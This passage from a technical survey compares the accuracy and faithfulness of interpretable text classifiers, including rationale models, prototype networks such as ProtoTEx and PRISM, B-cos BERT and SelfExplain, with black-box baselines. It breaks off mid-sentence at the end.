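| | DBpedia | 99.6 | 99.7 | −0.1 |
| | CEBaB | 82.1 | 81.2 | +0.9 |
| | Yelp | 97.8 | 97.8 | 0.0 |

These gaps may be a poor measure of how much accuracy a classifier loses by reading only an extract, because CLARITY's predictions can depend on words outside the rationale. BERT first processes the whole text, and CLARITY then selects from the resulting vectors, so the vector for "soup" can already contain information about "cold" and "rude". Jain and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their predictor only the extracted words. CLARITY also has an optional side channel from the backbone to the final classifier. If the rationale contained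 everything the model used, deleting the other words should rarely change the prediction. When Bailleux and colleagues deleted them, the prediction stayed the same for 94% of texts on DBpedia but only 83% on CEBaB.

On the film-review sentences of SST-2, the selection barely restricts what the classifier sees. CLARITY's rationales there average about 16 tokens, and Jain and colleagues report that such sentences average 17 words. The named concepts don't help much either. The ten most active ones always switched on together. Bailleux and colleagues changed them one at a time in five examples and report that four of the predictions hardly moved and the fifth flipped completely, whichever concept they changed. They acknowledge that the concepts seem to act as a group rather than as separate features.

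The black-box scores are also doubtful. On AG News and DBpedia, the scores for BERT, DeBERTa-large and CB-LLM are identical to those of Bhan and colleagues, so they probably come from that paper rather than from models trained alongside CLARITY. RoBERTa-large scores 92.3% on AG News, about three points less than the smaller RoBERTa reached in other work. The same table lists lower accuracies for LIME and SHAP than for the BERT model they explain. Post-hoc methods don't change a model's predictions, so the accuracies would be equal if LIME and SHAP had been applied to that model.

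CLARITY's gaps are near zero with both BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, apart from a loss of 0.9 points with RoBERTa-large on CEBaB, so its results can't show whether better backbones narrow the gap. RoBERTa-large depended more on unselected text. Its predictions from the rationale alone matched those from the full text 87% of the time, compared with 92% for BERT-base.

Dai and Goebel studied backbones smaller than BERT-base. They argue that weaker networks have more difficulty learning selection and prediction together, so selection would reduce their accuracy more. They trained rationale models on IMDB film reviews cut to 256 tokens, and the models could keep about 10% of those tokens. A small version of BERT then learned both from the labels and by imitating the selections and predictions of a rationale model built on BERT-base. Over ten seeds, this made the small models significantly more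 accurate.

The improvement suggests that the small models lost accuracy because they selected text poorly, not only because they saw less of it. A stronger backbone should then reduce the part of the accuracy loss that comes from training, but it can't recover evidence that the extract leaves out. Measuring the remaining loss would require a full-text model of the same small size that also learns from a larger full-text teacher, since otherwise only the rationale model would benefit from a teacher.

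## Predictions from stored examples

A prototype classifier compares each text with a set of prototypes, learned reference points that each stand for a group of similar training examples, and computes its prediction from the similarities. For example, a restaurant owner could learn that the model rated a review as negative because the review resembled earlier complaints about slow service. Most published text classifiers of this kind lose zero to three points of accuracy compared with black-box models. PRISM, a newer family of text generators, stays within 2.4 points of ordinary models on average, but it predicts text less well in every matched comparison.

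### From distances to class scores

Let e be the backbone's representation of the text. Each prototype pₖ is a list of numbers of the same length. Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, compute the similarity between the two as

sₖ = exp(−d(e, pₖ)/ψ²),

where d is the distance between the two points and ψ² is a constant, which they set to 10. The similarity is 1 if the points coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. In the simplest design, a class's score is a weighted sum of the similarities:

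score of class c = Σₖ w_ck · sₖ.

Suppose a customer loved the pasta but waited an hour for it. With three prototypes and invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Prototype | Distance | Similarity | Weight for positive | Weight for negative | Added to positive | Added to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delicious food" | 2 | 0.82 | 2 | 0 | 1.64 | 0 |
| "We waited forever" | 3 | 0.74 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.11 |
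| "Never going back" | 12 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Total | | | | | 1.64 | 2.01 |

The model predicts that the review is negative, with a probability of 59%. Removing the third prototype would lower the negative score to 1.11 and change the prediction to positive, so the model meets the causal test for interpretability by design.

A prototype is only useful to a reader if it lies close to real texts. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoTEx*, add two penalties to the training loss to achieve this:

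L₁ = average over prototypes of (min over texts of ‖pₖ − eᵢ‖²),
L₂ = average over texts of (min over prototypes of ‖eᵢ − pₖ‖²).

L₁ pulls every prototype towards at least one training text, and L₂ pulls every text towards at least one prototype. Neither penalty stops several prototypes from settling in the same spot. Hong and colleagues therefore use a diversity penalty,

L_div = σ(δ − d_min),

where σ is the sigmoid function, d_min is the distance between the two closest prototypes, and δ is the separation the researchers want. The penalty shrinks as the closest pair moves apart. Every ten passes through the data, they also match each prototype to the nearest training sentence, which gives a person something to read.

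A prototype layer restricts a classifier less than it seems to. If the model uses squared distances, the difference between two of them is

‖e − p₁‖² − ‖e − p₂‖² = −2e·(p₁ − p₂) + ‖p₁‖² − ‖p₂‖².

The right-hand side is a linear function of e, so two freely placed prototypes can reproduce any linear two-way classifier on the same backbone. The penalties limit where the prototypes can go, but a fine-tuned backbone can move the texts instead. If it placed every negative review beside a negative prototype, whatever the complaint, the label could leak, as it can through concept scores.

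### Reviews, recurrent networks and sentence prototypes

Ming and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, added prototypes to a recurrent network to build ProSeNet. Each prototype represents a whole text. Hong and colleagues object that a long review can praise the food but criticize the waiter and the price, so no single example resembles it closely. They also say that ProSeNet needs hundreds of prototypes.

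Their own model, ProtoryNet, matches each sentence to its nearest prototype and keeps only the similarity to that prototype. An LSTM reads the resulting sequence and predicts whether the review is positive. The table shows the models' accuracies in percent on six sets of reviews, with gaps in percentage points. The last column gives the number of prototypes the fine-tuned ProtoryNet needs.

| Data | LSTM | ProSeNet | Gap | DistilBERT | ProtoryNet, fine-tuned | Gap | ProtoryNet, frozen encoder | Prototypes |
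|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 87.1 | 86.3 | +0.8 | 93.1 | 91.4 | +1.7 | 87.1 | 8 |
| Amazon | 88.4 | 87.5 | +0.9 | 94.0 | 91.8 | +2.2 | 89.0 | 14 |
| Yelp | 95.2 | 93.2 | +2.0 | 96.7 | 96.2 | +0.5 | 94.1 | 15 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.7 | 86.9 | +0.8 | 90.3 | 88.1 | +2.2 | 77.1 | 23 |
| Hotels | 94.9 | 93.0 | +1.9 | 97.6 | 96.1 | +1.5 | 94.9 | 7 |
| Steam (games) | 86.4 | 83.4 | +3.0 | 95.5 | 92.4 | +3.1 | 87.6 | 17 |

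ProSeNet scored lower than the ordinary LSTM on all six data sets, by 1.6 points on average. Both models use the same kind of backbone, but ProSeNet was tested here as a rival model, so it may have been tuned less thoroughly than its developers would have tuned it.

The fine-tuned ProtoryNet scored 1.9 points lower than DistilBERT on average. ProtoryNet uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which has more than 256 million parameters, about four times as many as DistilBERT, so the loss due to the prototypes could be larger or smaller than 1.9 points. ProtoryNet's scores may also be slightly too high. Five of the six are identical to scores in a separate table that Hong and colleagues label as validation accuracy, and they used validation data to choose the number of prototypes.

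With a frozen encoder, ProtoryNet beat the LSTM on two data sets, tied on two and lost on two, although Hong and colleagues say that both versions outperform the LSTM. On Rotten Tomatoes, fine-tuning the encoder added 11 points. They note that fine-tuning can move sentences towards their prototypes, so some of the gain may come from the encoder sorting sentences by sentiment before the model compares them with the prototypes.

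Each model started with 200 prototypes. After the researchers removed the ones that sentences rarely matched and retrained the final layers, 7 to 23 prototypes were enough to keep the same accuracy. The 15 prototypes for Yelp fit on half a page and range from "I love this place" to "Food was terrible".

A reader who has checked all 15 prototypes still doesn't know how the LSTM combines them. When Hong and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a decision tree, accuracy fell by an average of 7 points, and by 13 on the Steam reviews. The tree received only a sentiment score for the prototype of each of the first ten sentences, which may explain part of the loss. Still, ProtoryNet's accuracy depends partly on the LSTM, which readers can't interpret.

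### Prototypes on pretrained transformers

ProtoTEx has a better-matched baseline and a simpler last step, which is a linear layer on the distances. Das and colleagues built it on BART-large, a pretrained transformer with both an encoder and a decoder. The task is to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles, with a test set of about 4,200 sentences. ProtoTEx uses 20 prototypes, only one of which represents sentences without propaganda, because those sentences have little else in common. Das and colleagues removed the constant term from the final layer so that all the information would pass through the prototypes.

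ProtoTEx and an ordinary BART-large classifier, trained with the same data, learning rate and batch size, both reached a macro F1 of 0.75. Das and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not reduce performance. The result supports this fairly well, although two scores that round to 0.75 can differ by almost 0.01. On propaganda sentences alone, F1 was 0.64 for ProtoTEx and 0.65 for BART-large.

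The match depended on the training procedure. A simple version, without the prototype for ordinary sentences, reached a macro F1 of only 0.62. Adding that prototype, and alternating between updates to the prototypes and updates to the encoder, raised the score to 0.69. Normalising the distances raised it to 0.75. Normalisation also made the prototypes more varied. The five training sentences nearest to each of the 20 prototypes included 17 different sentences out of a possible 100 without normalisation, and 88 with it. A comparison using only the simple version would have shown a loss of 13 points, most of it due to training rather than to the use of prototypes.

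Papers on later classifiers report similar or better results. Wen, Tan and Weber (2024), in *GAProtoNet*, use attention, a learned weighting, to set how much each prototype counts for a given text. *Language Model Meets Prototypes* (2024) describes a network of this design that either had the best score or came within 0.3 points of the original black box on five data sets, and examines versions with 10 to 40 prototypes. Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, compare prototypes with short spans of the text and report higher accuracy than non-interpretable baselines. Adding a prototype layer to a fine-tuned backbone rules out few of the classifiers it could learn, so near-ties are unsurprising, and a clear win over a black box on the same backbone suggests better training or a weak baseline.

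### PRISM: prototypes behind every next token

In a text generator, giving each prototype its own trainable weight for every token in the vocabulary would make the model far too large. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, avoid this by placing the prototypes in front of the output layer that a GPT-style decoder already has. Their models, called PRISM, have between 130 million and 1.6 billion parameters. (Yordanov and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, use the word "prototype" for internal communication channels rather than for groups of training examples.)

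At each position, an ordinary decoder computes a final list of numbers z and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the token scores. PRISM also computes the cosine similarity between z and each of several thousand prototypes. It sets negative similarities to zero and keeps the k highest as activations aᵢ. The weighted sum of the active prototypes approximates z, and a residual r makes up the difference:

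ẑ = Σ aᵢpᵢ,  r = z − ẑ,
token scores = Wr + Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ).

Each prototype has a fixed list of token scores, Wpᵢ, weighted by the prototype's activation. One prototype in the largest model is active after phrases such as "build a sense of", and gives high scores to "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". Training penalises the size of the residual and uses cosine versions of L₁ and L₂ to keep the prototypes close to real contexts. Ley and colleagues don't match each prototype to a single training example, because the same context can have many reasonable continuations.

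The two parts of the formula always add up to Wz, which is what an ordinary decoder computes. PRISM can therefore represent every function that the black box can, and any loss of accuracy comes from how the extra penalties affect training. The residual is an unrestricted side channel, so if someone deleted a prototype and let the model recompute the residual, the prediction wouldn't change. Ley and colleagues instead hold the residual fixed when they change a prototype, and the output does change.

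Ley and colleagues tested how much of the prediction depends on the side channel, or residual, by removing the residual and the prototypes in turn from a small model trained on simple children's stories. With 16 active prototypes, perplexity was 3.5. It rose to 6.6 without the residual and to more than 11,000 without the prototypes, so the prototypes account for most of the prediction. But a model that used only these prototypes would be much worse, unless it learned to compensate when trained without a residual. With 64 active prototypes, removing the residual raised perplexity only to 4.2, but the explanation was four times as long.

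### How PRISM compares with ordinary GPT models

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and ordinary GPT models with the same backbone, optimiser and data, then tested them, without further training, on seven tasks, mostly questions about common sense and school science. The table covers the five comparisons in which both models were trained on 10 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over the seven tasks, in percent. The last two columns show the tasks on which PRISM did worst and best relative to GPT, with the gap on each.

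| Data | Size | Perplexity: GPT | Perplexity: PRISM | Accuracy: GPT | Accuracy: PRISM | Gap | Worst task | Best task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124M | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23 | 42.91 | +1.32 | BoolQ, +2.9 | OpenBookQA, −0.2 |
| | 350M | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20 | 44.88 | +1.32 | ARC-Easy, +3.8 | WinoGrande, −0.7 |
| | 760M | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35 | 45.22 | +2.13 | BoolQ, +9.0 | OpenBookQA, −3.2 |
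| | 1.6B | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89 | 48.95 | −0.06 | BoolQ, +1.3 | OpenBookQA, −1.0 |
| Nemotron | 1.6B | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67 | 47.32 | +2.35 | ARC-Easy, +5.4 | BoolQ, +0.1 |

The largest model had both the best and the worst average, on different training data. Its settings also differed from those of the smaller models, so the tie on FineWeb-Edu doesn't show that the loss of accuracy disappears with size. The three smaller models had 8,192 prototypes, with up to 256 active at a time. The 1.6B model had 16,384, with 32 active and half the weight on the clustering penalties, and the paper describes it as a "later stronger run".

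Two of the seven tasks are almost useless for measuring the gap. WinoGrande offers two answers per question, and every model scored between 50% and 54%. On BoolQ, about 62% of the correct answers are "yes", and no model did noticeably better than always answering "yes" would. The nine-point loss at 760M probably reflects a change in how often the model answers "yes". Without these two tasks, the average loss on Nemotron grows to 3.2 points, and the result for the 1.6B model on FineWeb-Edu becomes a gain of 0.2. OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, so PRISM's 3.2-point gain there amounts to 16 questions. HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage, has about 10,000 questions and is the most precise of the seven. PRISM scored lower on it in all five comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.8 points.

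Perplexity is even more sensitive, and PRISM's was between 5% and 15% higher in all five. The size of the gap depends on the measure. Ley and Adebayo (2025) report in *PRISM* that the models stay within 5% of unconstrained ones on validation loss. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so at a perplexity of 15.5, a 5% higher loss means a perplexity about 15% higher.

The 50 billion tokens mentioned in the paper's abstract apply only to PRISM, since no GPT model was trained on more than 10 billion. On Nemotron, PRISM trained on 20 billion tokens was still 2.9 points less accurate than GPT trained on 10 billion, which exceeds the 2.5-point limit given in the abstract. With 50 billion tokens, PRISM reached 49.75%, compared with 49.67% for GPT with 10 billion. A GPT model trained on five times as much text would very likely have improved too. On FineWeb-Edu, PRISM trained on two passes through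 the data scored a point higher than a GPT model trained on one pass.

Ley and colleagues also report that average accuracy on four tasks rose from 40.6% to 43.3% when they trained a small linear controller for each task to strengthen or weaken active prototypes. GPT scored 40.4%, but it did not learn from each task's labelled training questions as the controllers did. The fairer comparison is with a controller that used features from a sparse autoencoder on the same PRISM model, which raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. This suggests that the prototypes are convenient for making corrections, but not that PRISM is more accurate than a GPT model with equal supervision.

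### Do people see the same similarities?

A prototype explains a prediction only if a person can see why the model treats two texts as similar. The underlying language model computes that similarity from numbers that people cannot interpret. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, report competitive accuracy for their prototype classifier but acknowledge this limit, and say that interpreting learned text prototypes is still an open research problem.

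The Yelp examples in Hong and colleagues' paper include both good and bad matches. ProtoryNet pairs a sentence about returning for lunch with a prototype about a tasty lunch. It also pairs "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" with a prototype from a customer who would rather spend that kind of money somewhere with good service. Both of these sentences are about price, but they express opposite opinions.

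In a survey of 111 people, Hong and colleagues asked which prototype best fitted a given sentence. People agreed with ProtoryNet's choice significantly more often than with ProSeNet's. The test was rather easy, because the alternatives were two randomly chosen prototypes and "none of the above". A random prototype is a poor match for most sentences, so someone can pick the model's choice without finding it very similar.

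Image classifiers did badly on a more direct test. Davoodi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, showed people 1,984 pairs of a prototype and the part of a new image that the model had matched to it. Even for the best method, people considered only 43% of the pairs conceptually close. Text may be easier to judge, since a person can read a whole sentence but has to guess which feature of an image patch matters.

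Das and colleagues tested whether ProtoTEx's examples help people do the task themselves. Without help, participants recognised propaganda 59% of the time. Others saw the model's prediction along with the training sentences that represented its five most influential prototypes. The researchers then selected answers to simulate models of different accuracy:

| Model's accuracy | People's accuracy with prediction and examples |
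|---|---|
| 0% | 26% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 100% | 84% |

The help improved people's accuracy when the model was usually right, but anyone who copied the model would have scored higher, at 75% or 100%. When the model was wrong, the examples alone lowered people's accuracy to 38%, so they made the model's mistakes more convincing.

In a second study, participants saw the examples and guessed what ProtoTEx had predicted. They were right 50% of the time, compared with 43% for people who saw random training sentences. The published percentages are consistent with 60 answers per group, in which case the difference is four answers and could easily be due to chance.

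Ley and colleagues did not test PRISM's prototypes with people. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the names and descriptions. The researchers showed that the prototypes can control the output. They found 86 whose favoured tokens matched a list of sexual terms, and subtracted five times each one's contribution to the token scores. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15, while the rating for writing quality barely changed. But some of the 86 concerned gender in general rather than sex. Explanations also take a lot of work to read, because each token in the largest FineWeb-Edu model can draw on 32 prototypes, so a 20-token sentence can involve up to 640 activations.

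## Explanations built into the layers of BERT and RoBERTa

Two other designs give the classifier the whole text and keep nearly all of the backbone. B-cos language models change the arithmetic in each layer so that the score for a class can be split exactly among the words of the text. With BERT as the backbone, they lose about one to three points of accuracy. SelfExplain adds two explanation layers beside an ordinary classifier. It matched or beat the black-box model in nine of ten comparisons, but the label it predicts does not depend on those layers.

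### Dividing a score among the words

A deep network can behave like a linear model for one text at a time. If x is the list of word vectors, the score of a class is

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x),

where the weights W(x) and the constant b(x) change with the text. Multiplying each word's vector by its weights gives that word's contribution. In an ordinary network, though, the constant belongs to no particular word, and the weights often pick out words that have nothing to do with the task.

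Böhle, Fritz and Schiele addressed both problems for image classifiers in *B-cos Networks* (2022). They removed the constants and replaced the basic operation of each layer. An ordinary unit computes w·x + b. A B-cos unit computes

(ŵ·x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1),

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and the cosine is 1 if ŵ and x point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With B = 1 the second factor disappears, and the unit is linear. With a larger B, the unit responds less to inputs that don't match its weights.

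Take ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and three inputs of length 5:

| Input | Cosine | Output, B = 1 | Weights, B = 2 | Contributions, B = 2 | Output, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1.00 | 5.0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.8 + 3.2 | 5.0 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 4.8 | (0.58, 0.77) | 2.3 + 2.3 | 4.6 |
| (5, 0) | 0.60 | 3.0 | (0.36, 0.48) | 1.8 + 0 | 1.8 |

The output can never exceed the length of the input, and it reaches that length only when the input and the weights point in the same direction. For a unit to produce a high output, its weights therefore have to align with the patterns that matter for the task. Raising B increases the penalty for poor alignment. A cosine of 0.6 reduces the output to 40% below its maximum with B = 1 and 64% below it with B = 2.

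The other parts of a transformer also fit the scheme. Attention averages word vectors with weights that depend on the text, and the usual activation function multiplies each number by a factor that depends on it. Without added constants, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the product of these matrices is a single matrix, W(x). The contributions then add up exactly to the class score.

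Contributions that add up exactly to the output still don't show how it would change if a word were removed. With B = 2, the second coordinate of (3, 4) contributes 3.2 to an output of 5. Setting that coordinate to zero lowers the output to 1.1 instead of 1.8, because the weight on the first coordinate also shrinks. In a B-cos version of BERT, every word can affect the weights on every other word in this way. *B-cos LM*, the paper that brought the method to text, notes that the word "good" in "not good" sometimes gets a positive score and sometimes a negative one, even when the phrase has the same meaning.

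### What the conversion does to BERT's accuracy

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted pretrained models instead of training new ones. They removed all constants from BERT, along with the activation function just before the output, and replaced the linear operations with B-cos ones that start from BERT's own weights. These changes disturb the network, so it has to recover during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which rewards high absolute scores and so further encourages alignment.

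The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is fairly well matched because both models had the same backbone, labels, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The accuracies are averages over three runs. Half of the AG News and IMDB test examples also served as validation data, which may have made both models' scores slightly too high.

On AG News, the B-cos version of BERT lost about one point of accuracy. On IMDB, it reached 91.00%, compared with 94.06% for ordinary BERT, which means it made about 50% more errors. IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, so chance in the choice of reviews can't explain a gap that large. An earlier version of the paper, which used B = 1.5 on IMDB instead of 1.25, reported a loss of 4.2 points.

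The third data set, HateXplain, consists of online posts that the model classifies as toxic or not. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy loss of about one point, but their detailed results list 80.77% for ordinary BERT and 78.64% for the B-cos version, a gap of 2.1 points. With 1,924 test posts, that gap is statistically significant if the two models classify fewer than about 23% of the posts differently. Wang and colleagues describe the results for DistilBERT and RoBERTa as similar.

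On IMDB, they also tried other ways of making the conversion:

| Training | Accuracy | Gap | Training steps (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 94.06 | – | 6.7 |
| B-cos, random starting weights | 88.25 | +5.81 | 4.3 |
| B-cos, converted and fine-tuned together | 91.00 | +3.06 | 4.3 |
| B-cos, fine-tuned first, then converted | 91.27 | +2.79 | 10.0 |
| B-cos, 5 passes of extra pretraining | 91.45 | +2.61 | 12.3 |
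| B-cos, 10 passes | 92.19 | +1.87 | 21.3 |
| B-cos, 20 passes | 92.87 | +1.19 | 37.0 |

For the last three rows, the converted model was first trained to fill in hidden words in 25,000 Wikipedia sentences. This more than halved the loss of accuracy, and the gap was still shrinking after 20 passes. Much of the original three-point loss therefore seems to come from damage to what BERT had learned in pretraining, and at most 1.2 points of it here from the B-cos arithmetic itself. The ordinary BERT did not get the extra pretraining, but 25,000 sentences would probably add little to the 16 gigabytes of text it had already been trained on.

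### Accuracy as B rises

On HateXplain, Wang and colleagues trained B-cos BERT three times at each of seven values of B. The last column shows comprehensiveness, which is how much the predicted class's probability dropped when they hid the words with the highest contributions, averaged over hiding from 10% to 90% of the words. Each gap is the difference from ordinary BERT's 80.77%.

| B | Accuracy | Gap | Comprehensiveness |
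|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 78.57 | +2.20 | 55.1 |
| 1.25 | 79.23 | +1.54 | 59.0 |
| 1.50 | 78.10 | +2.67 | 59.6 |
| 1.75 | 77.41 | +3.36 | 59.2 |
| 2.00 | 77.48 | +3.29 | 54.4 |
| 2.25 | 70.44 | +10.33 | 35.8 |
| 2.50 | 73.55 | +7.22 | 27.1 |

Between B = 1 and B = 2, accuracy changes by less than two points, and the order of neighbouring values is uncertain. The model with B = 1.5 is half a point less accurate than the one with B = 1 here, but half a point more accurate in a separate table for the same data set. More clearly, the model with B = 1 already loses two points, even without extra pressure for alignment. Keeping the constants and the activation function didn't help, since that version reached only 77.65% with B = 1.5. This fits the results on IMDB, where disturbing the pretrained weights seemed to matter more than any one feature of the new design.

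Accuracy falls sharply when B is above 2. The explanations become sparser as B rises, because fewer words have nonzero contributions. In the original image networks, weights matched their inputs steadily better as B rose to 2.5. In BERT, the best-matched weights also matched more closely at 2.5, but others hardly matched their inputs.

The models with a large B also relied more on crude cues. About 60% of the HateXplain posts are toxic, and the model with B = 2.5 classified too many posts as toxic. Among posts containing the word "black", 49% are labelled toxic. Ordinary BERT classified 53% of them as toxic, and B-cos BERT classified 57% with B = 1.5 and 74% with B = 2.5. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 102 posts. If so, B-cos BERT classified only four more posts as toxic than ordinary BERT with B = 1.5, but 21 more with B = 2.5.

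### Are the contributions a better explanation?

Wang and colleagues compared B-cos contributions with six post-hoc methods applied to ordinary BERT, including LIME. Besides measuring comprehensiveness, they joined two texts of different classes, such as a sports report and a technology report, and measured how much of the positive contribution to "sports" fell on the sports half. A method that ignores the class would score 50%.

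| Data | Comprehensiveness: best post-hoc | Comprehensiveness: B-cos | Joined texts: best post-hoc | Joined texts: B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 52.2 | 64.2 | 84.5 | 87.9 |
| IMDB | 58.3 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| HateXplain | 44.9 | 59.7 | 67.2 | 77.6 |

B-cos leads in five of the six comparisons. A post-hoc method did slightly better on the joined IMDB reviews, although the paper calls B-cos explanations "consistently" more faithful. With RoBERTa on AG News, a post-hoc method scored 90.4% on the joined texts and B-cos scored 86.6%.

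B-cos BERT's lead in comprehensiveness comes partly from the model rather than the explanation. LIME's score on IMDB rose from 51 to 70 when the researchers applied it to B-cos BERT instead of ordinary BERT, evidently because B-cos BERT's predictions change more when words are hidden. B-cos BERT's own contributions scored 75 in that experiment, so their advantage over LIME on the same model is about five points, not 24. Training with the ordinary loss lowered B-cos BERT's comprehensiveness on HateXplain by ten points but slightly raised its score on the joined texts.

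Five people with a background in computer science or linguistics rated explanations of 100 short texts from 1 to 5. B-cos averaged 3.4 for how easy its explanations were to follow, and the best of three post-hoc methods averaged 2.9. The averages for agreement with human reasoning were 3.5 and 3.2. Both differences were statistically significant. The ratings show that B-cos highlights more sensible words, but the exact sum is better evidence than any rating of whether the colours match the computation, because people can't see that from a coloured sentence.

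### SelfExplain's two added layers

*SelfExplain* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) adds two layers on top of the backbone without changing the backbone's computations. Both layers explain a prediction through phrases that a grammar parser extracts from the sentence.

The first layer scores the phrases in the input. Let u be the backbone's vector for the whole sentence and uⱼ the average of the word vectors in phrase j. The layer computes

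tⱼ = g(uⱼ) − g(u),  sⱼ = softmax(W_v tⱼ + b_v),

where g sets negative numbers to zero and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The researchers interpret sⱼ as the class probabilities without phrase j. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for "the good soup arrived late", and sⱼ gives it 0.35 for the phrase "the good soup", the relevance of the phrase is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55.

The second layer stores a vector for every phrase in the training set, retrieves the five or ten phrases with the highest cosine similarity to u, and predicts the label from a weighted sum of their vectors. For a film review that complains about the lack of a compelling narrative, it retrieved "empty theatres" and "tumble weed". The layer selects these phrases by similarity and does not measure their influence, although the paper calls them the most influential training phrases.

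All the parts learn together from the loss

L = L_Y + α · L_G + β · L_L,

where L_Y penalises wrong labels from the ordinary classifier, L_G wrong labels from the retrieved phrases, and L_L wrong labels from the input phrases. Rajagopal and colleagues set α and β to 0.1.

They tested the design on RoBERTa and on XLNet, another pretrained transformer. SST-5 is a five-grade version of SST-2, TREC contains questions to sort into 6 or 50 types, and SUBJ asks whether a sentence is subjective. The table shows accuracies in percent when the model retrieves five phrases.

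| Data | RoBERTa | SelfExplain | Gap | XLNet | SelfExplain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.8 | 95.1 | −0.3 | 93.4 | 94.6 | −1.2 |
| SST-5 | 53.5 | 54.3 | −0.8 | 53.8 | 55.2 | −1.4 |
| TREC-6 | 97.0 | 97.6 | −0.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | +0.2 |
| TREC-50 | 89.0 | 89.4 | −0.4 | 82.8 | 83.0 | −0.2 |
| SUBJ | 96.2 | 96.3 | −0.1 | 96.2 | 96.4 | −0.2 |

SelfExplain scored higher in nine of ten comparisons, but most of the gains are tiny. The TREC test sets have about 500 questions each and SUBJ has 1,000 sentences, so each of the six gaps on those datasets is only one to three examples. The largest gap overall, on SST-5, is about 15 of 1,101 sentences. The ten results aren't independent, because both backbones were tested on the same examples, and the two SST tasks share much of their text, as do the two TREC tasks.

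The tuning also favoured SelfExplain a little. The researchers tried four values each for α and β, settings that the black box doesn't have. They also report SST-2 results on the development set instead of a test set. The gains may still be real, since extra training signals can help a network, but the results are better evidence that SelfExplain has no visible loss of accuracy than that it improves accuracy.

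### Constraining a prediction or accompanying it

SelfExplain takes its label from the ordinary classifier alone:

label probabilities = softmax(W_y g(u) + b_y).

Neither the phrase scores nor the retrieved phrases appear in this formula. If someone deleted both layers after training, or replaced their output with random phrases, every label would stay the same. The added layers accompany the prediction. They affect it only during training, when their losses help shape the backbone. A concept bottleneck, by contrast, constrains the prediction, because the label has to be computed from the concept scores:

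constraining: text → backbone → explanation → label
accompanying: text → backbone → label, and backbone → explanation

SelfExplain's design therefore makes it fail the causal test for interpretability, although the paper presents it as inherently interpretable. Its structure is closer to the two-output black box that would serve as a control for a concept bottleneck.

An accompanying component can't restrict what the classifier computes, so the accuracy gap should be small. If someone attached the layer to a finished, frozen black box, the gap would be exactly zero, as with post-hoc methods, even if the layer only named two words at random. Unchanged accuracy is then not evidence that the explanation is good, or that an interpretable model can match a black box.

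Rajagopal and colleagues offer evidence that the layers are connected to the classifier. With XLNet on SST-2, the labels from the input-phrase layer agreed with the classifier's at an F1 of 96.6%, and those from the retrieval layer at 100%. But parts trained on the same labels will mostly agree even if neither explains the other. The separately fine-tuned copies of BERT that Sellam and colleagues compared agreed about as often on SST-2.

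The retrieval layer's perfect agreement suggests that one could drop the ordinary classifier and predict from the five retrieved phrases with no loss, but the phrases would constrain the prediction only in a formal sense. The layer chooses them by comparing them with u, a vector that already contains the classifier's prediction. With thousands of phrases available, it can pick five negative ones for every negative review, much as the selector of a rationale model can reveal the label through its choice of words. In another experiment, a BERT classifier given only the retrieved phrases was right 93% of the time, compared with 90% for one given the full sentence. The phrases can hardly contain more evidence about a film than its review does, so they must be conveying the model's prediction.

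This also makes one of the human studies harder to interpret. Three people guessed the model's decisions on 16 sentences, and explanations improved their guesses by 22% on average. But a person who sees "empty theatres" can guess that the model classified the sentence as negative without learning anything about why.

The phrase scores have somewhat better support. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring phrase from 50 sentences, the model's accuracy fell by about 14 points. Removing a random phrase of the same length would show how much of that drop comes from deleting any phrase of that length. Even if removing the highest-scoring phrase reduced accuracy more, the scores would still explain a black box from the outside, as LIME does.

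B-cos models fall between these cases. Their contributions are the actual terms of the class score, so the explanation can't diverge from the prediction. The constraint applies to the form of the calculation and removes no words from it, which is why the accuracy loss can be small and why the explanation guarantees less than a rationale does. In a rationale model, the predictor receives only the extracted words. When a B-cos model gives four words all the credit, the other words may still have set the weights on those four, through twelve layers that a reader can't interpret.

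### B-cos layers in GPT-2 and Llama

Wang and colleagues also converted two text generators, the smallest GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They set B to a low value, 1.1, and left the output layer unchanged. They then trained the converted GPT-2 on 500,000 sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the converted Llama on four million.

The paper lists a perplexity of 3.10 for GPT-2 and 3.04 for its B-cos version, and 2.51 and 2.64 for the two versions of Llama. These numbers are almost certainly losses, the logarithms of perplexity. The GPT model of similar size in the PRISM experiments had a perplexity of 21, and e^3.10 is 22. Converted in this way, the results are:

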